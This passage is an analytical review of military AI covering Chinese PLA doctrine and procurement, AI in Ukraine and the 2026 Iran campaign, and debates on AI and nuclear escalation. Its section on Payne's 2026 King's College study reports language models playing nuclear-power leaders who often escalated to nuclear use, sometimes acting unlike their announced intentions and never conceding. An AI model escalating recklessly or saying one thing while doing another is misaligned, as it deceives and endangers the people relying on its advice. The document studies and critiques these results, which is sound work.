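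Buying a finished product is quicker. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that in 2025 NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, the descendant of Project Maven, from the American company Palantir. Buying this way makes armed forces dependent on a foreign supplier. *The Military Balance 2026*, which Defence24's *Global military balance in 2026* summarises, describes Europe as critically dependent on the United States for intelligence, cloud computing and space systems, and forecasts that some of these dependencies will last well beyond 2030. Some Asian governments are trying to limit the same risk. IISS's *Cloud Adoption For National Security And Defence Purposes* (2026) found that Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand are combining commercial cloud services with systems under their own control, or moving to the cloud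 in phases.

### The PLA, from weapons to command

Chinese doctrine gives AI a larger role than most Western plans do. The PLA uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI is central to command, intelligence and weapons. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) identifies the turning point as the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese National Defense University text that treats intelligentised warfare as the dominant form of future war. Chinese strategists had concentrated since the 1990s on "informatisation", meaning networks and data, a stage the PLA had still not completed in 2023.

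The fullest recent account by an institute analyst is *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), a chapter published in October 2025 by the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation. Nouwens wrote it while a senior fellow at the IISS, so it reflects the institute's expertise but is not an IISS publication. The chapter describes a shift of interest from AI in weapons, which outsiders can already observe in uncrewed systems, to AI in command. PLA researchers consider an eventual "command brain" essential to intelligentised warfare but distant.

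Simulated battles are supposed to train officers who have never fought a war and to produce data from which a command system could learn. But a system trained on this data will also learn any mistaken assumptions the designers built into the simulator. The PLA's own researchers worry about bias, reliability and political risk, and about the shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people.

Nouwens says nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA, because reliable information is not systematically available. The chapter suggests tracking Chinese civilian decision-making software instead. This might show what is technically possible, but a delivery company can test its software on millions of real orders, while an army at peace has no comparable way to test its own.

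Nouwens also warns that AI in command would probably raise the risk of escalation, because it would be harder to understand how the PLA reached its decisions and on what data. For example, if an American commander withdrew a ship to signal restraint, but Chinese officers relied on software that classed the movement as preparation for an attack, the signal might have the opposite effect, and the Americans would not know why. The warning is conditional and based on reasoning about a system that does not yet exist. It deserves attention mainly because the PLA has a motive to build one. Nouwens suggests that corruption at the top could lead China's leaders to see AI as a way around disloyal commanders.

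*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown's CSET, instead uses more than 9,000 public requests from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents. A language model then translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the translations against the Chinese text.

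The requests are much more specific than doctrine. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events from public data, find American ships and submarines, or produce deepfakes. One unit wanted to score people's security risk partly by whether they had registered on dangerous websites, such as gambling sites. Some requests specified advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD or models from DeepSeek.

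Most of the budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of rapid experimentation. That reading is plausible and fits the 2020 contracts in the institute's 2023 paper, which averaged about $251,000. But a short deadline in a request shows only what the army hoped for, and the researchers do not know which projects produced anything that worked. Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old, which is odd if the army wanted new ideas.

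The two studies are useful for different purposes. Writings by PLA researchers can explain why the army wants AI in command and what the researchers fear about it, but they may describe ambitions that no unit has tried to realise. A request for bids shows that some part of the PLA wanted something specific enough to offer money for it. But public requests leave out classified work and are aimed especially at companies new to defence, so they probably over-represent small software projects. Other researchers also cannot easily check the CSET findings. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive.

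CSET and Nouwens agree that the PLA wants machines to help its officers decide. CSET stresses doubts about the officers' judgement as the motive, while Nouwens stresses their possible disloyalty, and the two motives could well coexist. The institute took up doctrine again in its *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment 2026* (2026), which has a special chapter on how the military doctrines of major and regional powers will shape future warfare. The volume also covers emerging technology, but press coverage such as Aaj News' *Any conflict over Taiwan would risk US-China nuclear escalation, study finds* concentrated on the nuclear arms race.

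### AI in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers evidence of AI in use. *The Military Balance 2026*, which covers events in 2025, describes the war as a continuing source of new technology and tactics, particularly in uncrewed systems and AI, according to Defence24's summary. Its example is Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine launched drones from trucks inside Russia and destroyed aircraft of Russia's long-range bomber force. The operation was clearly effective, but surprise and cheap drones may explain its success better than AI does.

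Russia has meanwhile taken the lead in drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, a link that jammers cannot cut. AI can also help against jamming, because software can steer a drone over the last stretch after its radio link fails. Ukrainian companies are developing such software that works on many types of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The popularity of cable-controlled drones suggests that AI guidance has not yet made human pilots unnecessary.

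Ukraine has adopted software in almost the opposite way from NATO. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ukraine's forces lacked the software for essential intelligence tasks when Russia invaded in February 2022, and they accepted help from private technology companies, which then tried to shape what intelligence the army asked for. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes growth from the bottom up, with immediate fixes instead of a coherent strategy. Soare noted that an idea could reach the front in weeks and that the enemy might defeat it a few weeks later. A ten-year procurement process could not keep up with that pace, but an army at peace has less reason to tolerate a patchwork of short-lived tools.

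Ukraine has fielded AI in its battlefield-management software, Delta, which includes a module that analyses drone video. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes a claim that the AI finds roughly 70% of enemy equipment and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect a target. Judging that figure would also require knowing how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The same article reports that manufacturers rushed out AI targeting products earlier in the war, that not all of them proved effective, and that there are no shared benchmarks for comparing them.

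Kirichenko (2025) makes the boldest claim about AI's effect, writing for the US Army War College that it had raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50% to around 80%. That would be an enormous gain if similar crews had attacked similar targets with and without the software. If the best units received it first, their skill would account for some of the improvement. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) had reached a more cautious conclusion a few months earlier. Both could be right if AI works well on the drones that carry it but most drones still lack it.

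### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, too late for *The Military Balance 2026* to cover, so the best accounts of AI in that war come from outside the institute. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven, a decision-support system, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The American commander has said that humans make the final decisions.

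Vision of Humanity reports that American forces had already tried Maven in Ukraine, which one US general called its "laboratory". The political scientist Steven Feldstein argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that what was new in Iran was the scale. Maven's history is something of a counterexample to the institute's account of slow adoption, because a force with incompatible aircraft and poor procurement methods still put AI at the centre of a major campaign nine years after the programme began with drone video.

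The long list of targets Maven produced doesn't show whether it made the campaign more successful, because a commander could have struck many of them without it. Chatham House found it unclear exactly how the Americans were using the software, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* described the degree of human oversight as unclear.

The worst known error was the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Preliminary findings from the American military's investigation indicate that the strike used targeting data about nine years out of date. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. A guest commentary for RUSI attributes the error to the pace of the campaign. Planners confirmed every pairing of weapon and target before the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In 2026, the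 commentary argues, shortening the process to seconds removed the time in which someone would have checked the age of the data.

This explanation is plausible, but old or mistaken information has caused such disasters without AI, including the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. To determine what part the software played in Minab, investigators would have to establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether it displayed the date of its information, and how much time the officer who approved the strike had to review the target.

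## Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely: Survival and the Shangri-La Dialogue

Haste may have contributed to the bombing of the school in Minab, and it would matter far more in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Several writers in *Survival*, the institute's journal, argue that AI will give people less time to think before they escalate, or make them less inclined to think. Nobody has data on nuclear wars involving AI, so the debate relies on reasoning, historical analogy and simulation.

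### How autonomous weapons could start a war

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) contains the most detailed scenario. Altmann is a physicist and Sauer teaches international relations. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article calls for a ban.

They start by arguing that autonomous weapons will spread easily. A nuclear bomb requires ores and centrifuges, but autonomy is mostly software, which spies can steal and anyone can copy. Civilian industry supplies much of the rest. The price of lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Any country developing remotely controlled armed drones could build a crude autonomous weapon, and the number of such countries rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. If one leading power deployed these weapons, others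 would probably follow. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a rival did.

They next assume that speed is an advantage in combat. An autonomous drone can fire before a remotely controlled one, which has to wait for its operator's signal. Each side therefore has a reason to remove people from the decision to fire, even if both would prefer to keep them involved.

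Suppose two countries in a severe crisis have swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. One program misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires. The other swarm detects a real attack and returns fire. By the time an officer on either side has worked out what happened, the two countries are at war. Neither country could have tested how the two programs would interact, because neither had the other's software.

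Altmann and Sauer point out that interacting algorithms have already escalated out of control in civilian life. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Automated trading also played a large part in the New York "flash crash" of May 2010. That crash ended when the exchange's circuit breakers suspended trading, but no authority could suspend a war in the same way.

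Such swarms pose a nuclear danger because cheap drones arriving from many directions might disable missile launchers, command posts or antennas. An attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but the possibility of one would make a nuclear-armed rival more nervous.

The market analogy shows that algorithms can interact disastrously, but it is less useful for estimating how often armed forces would let them. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders have a reason to keep people involved, because swarms might destroy their own side's forces. They also limit their argument to rivals that both have autonomous weapons. Even then, a drone battle would become a nuclear war only if a government chose to use nuclear weapons, and the scenario barely covers that choice.

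A ban would be hard to enforce because an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely controlled one, and its owner could change the software back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest fitting weapons with secure recorders so that investigators could check afterwards whether a person had chosen the target.

### Attack, defence and the fear of a first strike

In *Artificial Intelligence*, also published in *Survival*, Payne (2018) asked whether AI is a revolution in strategic affairs and argued that it could change strategy more deeply than nuclear weapons had. Nuclear weapons were enormously destructive, but frightened and fallible people still decided how to use them. With AI, something other than a human mind might shape the decision.

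Part of the argument is that an algorithm slightly slower or less accurate than its opponent's might lose nearly every engagement, whereas even a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a much stronger country. Since nobody can be sure before a war whose software is better, governments could take great risks based on a wrong guess.

Payne also expected AI to favour the attacker, who has the initiative and may overwhelm the defence before it can respond. People value what they have more than what they might gain, and they gamble more when they are losing. Both tendencies help human defenders hold on, but Payne argued that a machine would not share them.

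The defence analyst Singer makes a good case for caution about this in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Before 1914, many people believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This belief hastened the war, and four years of trench warfare showed it was wrong. Predictions that AI will favour attack may be just as wrong, but they could still do harm if governments act on them.

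An advantage for the attacker would matter most against missile submarines. Payne imagined shoals of underwater robots in narrow sea passages, detecting submarines by tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. A country that thought it was about to lose its second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack, would have a strong reason to fire early.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues more hopefully that the more confident a state is that its second-strike forces could retaliate, the less it needs to take chances with AI in its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system illustrates the chances a less confident state might take. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Historians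 disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

This account of who would take the risk is plausible, but confidence in second-strike forces itself depends on AI. If Payne's robots worked, or if a government merely believed they did, the confidence that Horowitz relies on would weaken, first in the countries with the smallest or most exposed arsenals.

### People and their machine advisers

In the April–May 2026 issue of IISS's *Survival*, Nathan Orlando examines how people's judgement has helped to prevent nuclear war. The best-known case is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Altmann and Sauer mention other false alarms, one of which began when someone loaded a training tape into an early-warning computer.

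These cases show that a sceptical person can stop a machine's error, but they are a biased sample. If the officer had believed the alarm and his superiors had launched, nobody would be left to study the case. The people involved also had time to check the warning, because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

Payne's 2018 article gives a deeper reason to want people involved: governments often discover what they want only after fighting has begun. A president might order a system to protect the country's credibility and then, after the first deaths, decide that a ceasefire matters more. The system could keep escalating to meet the original instruction. In the Cuban missile crisis, fear and confusion were part of how leaders worked out a settlement.

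Keeping a person in charge is not enough if that person defers to the software. In the same issue as Orlando, Anwar Mhajne argues that AI can make human biases look neutral and so displace moral judgement and critical assessment. For example, if a program learned from officers who tended to see any Chinese naval exercise as a threat, its output would reflect their suspicion as a figure, say an 87% probability of attack. A commander who would have argued with a suspicious colleague might accept that number. However, researchers can check a program for such a bias by running it on thousands of past exercises, which they can't do with an officer.

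Anna Gielas proposed a partial remedy in the August–September 2025 issue of IISS's *Survival*. Gielas argued that the interfaces of autonomous weapons must keep people engaged so that they remain mentally ready to step in, because someone who has watched a screen for hours without having to do anything is a poor safeguard.

Horowitz expects this problem to change with experience. When a technology is new, people tend to overestimate how well it works and stop looking for its mistakes. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology works better than its users believe. Eventually trust may match performance. Horowitz therefore thinks those who fear AI and those who play down the danger could both be right at different times.

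That seems sensible but offers limited comfort, because a government in the early period would not know it was overconfident, and a crisis could arrive before it found out. Horowitz also accepts that AI in nuclear forces is too new for anyone to measure its effect on stability. Among other measures, he proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that rivals could explain an accident before it led to a battle.

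### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, reports the experiment that has received the most attention. Kenneth Payne also wrote the 2018 article, whose author note lists him at King's. The Carnegie Council (2021) introduced him as a King's academic who had written *I, Warbot*, a book that the new study cites as his earlier work.

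Payne had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at once.

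The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level, counting a game against itself twice.

| Model | Nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News reports focused on a figure of 95%, which refers to two different results. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the theatre of war, were used in 95% of games. Both figures are percentages of games, not of the models' individual decisions. The second may be slightly too high, because it appears to count every option above the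 lowest level of nuclear use, including two that are only threats.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell this had happened.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. This conclusion is reasonable, but the deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

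GPT-5.2's late gambles are also hard to reconcile with Payne's 2018 claim that machines would not share the human tendency to gamble when losing. Payne reported in a 2025 paper that the same tendency emerges in language models, presumably because they learn from human writing.

The rules probably account for much of the escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, the instructions told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they told the models that backing down would drive away allies. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But the game gave them little reason to concede, and it had no human players for comparison. Payne does cite an earlier experiment in which language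 models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner. The difference suggests that the design of the game matters at least as much as the use of AI, so neither set of results can be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Payne's study is better evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with how someone describes the crisis, which would matter to any government that asked for such advice. Newer models have replaced the three he tested and may behave differently.

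### Whether leaders would let a machine decide

Singer's main reply to the King's study is that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a language model. There are no data from nuclear wars to train one on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. A US law passed for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer thinks politics is the strongest barrier, because elected leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share power.

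This is convincing about the final order, but Payne does not dispute it. He writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he is concerned about the advice and analysis that come before them. Singer doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, but a leader with only a few minutes may not have formed one.

The two sides also disagree about the facts. Singer maintains that armed forces are not spending their AI money on nuclear decisions, and notes that no such project appeared among the 9,000 PLA requests CSET studied. Those requests excluded classified work, where one would expect to find such projects. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to build AI into nuclear command and control. It warns that commanders under pressure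 may receive an algorithm's list of options that leaves out the more creative ones. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software sorts warnings and drafts options while a person gives the order.

Singer does think that AI is making nuclear war more likely, but for other reasons. One is an arms race in which every country is afraid to come second. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, but few leaders would accept being that far behind in AI. Another is miscalculation, because rivals can't count algorithms the way they count missiles, and they tend to exaggerate what they can't see. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

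The last way AI could make nuclear war more likely is by reducing the time for a decision. Singer estimates that hypersonic gliders, which steer around sensors, cut that time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. AI helps to guide the gliders, but the warning is shorter because of the path they fly, so the argument applies more strongly to missiles than to AI. It still supports the worry about haste that Altmann and Sauer raised in 2017.

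### What officials said in Singapore

On 30 May 2026 the Shangri-La Dialogue held a session called "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability". Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, said that AI speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting so much that people cannot assess the situation in time. According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, he predicted that people would then "act irrationally, and the actions will be extreme".

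General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, called AI "a huge risk in escalation" but said armed forces would use it anyway and already were, citing Ukraine, where AI helps to anticipate Russian attacks.

According to Mothership, Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at China's National Defense University, said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the war with Iran. He said this might make armed forces more effective but could also take the war in an uncontrolled direction. Meng also repeated China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and proposed that all five recognised nuclear powers make the same promise. *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026), the state newspaper's account, led with his call for major powers to take responsibility for stability.

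Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, was the only speaker from outside defence. She was concerned that nobody knows where "the trigger is pulled", which could be thousands of kilometres away. She said AI might one day help to protect civilians, but so far she saw only harm.

This emphasis came from one panel. The Dialogue as a whole did not rank AI dangers above nuclear ones, although some headlines, such as News Times' *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026), suggested that it had. Even on that panel, News Times reported, nuclear weapons featured heavily. AI came up in almost every session, though not in Hegseth's speech, but in DW's view rivalry between the United States and China dominated the talks. The summit produced no agreement on military AI.

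Shephard Media's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats* describes an earlier special session on AI and cyber warfare at the 2018 Dialogue, the first of its kind there. It is unclear whether ministers talked about AI more in 2026 than in 2023, 2024 or 2025, since nobody seems to have counted, but the war with Iran gave them a recent example to debate.

Such statements reflect both officials' concerns and their governments' positions. Meng criticised American targeting while the PLA was also investing heavily in military AI, and a ban on first use would suit a country with a smaller arsenal. Eichelsheim's remark is perhaps more revealing, because he acknowledged a danger that he expected his own side to increase. Horowitz notes that China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. These promises are useful, but outsiders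 cannot check whether they are kept.

Summit speeches also tend to be general. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, complained that the Dialogue's topics are too broad to address problems in particular fields, though RSIS helps run a rival forum on digital defence. Zakria took part in Pakistan's 2025 conflict with India and may know better than most academics how little time a commander has. But his experience cannot show how much more likely the use of nuclear weapons becomes when commanders have less time to decide.
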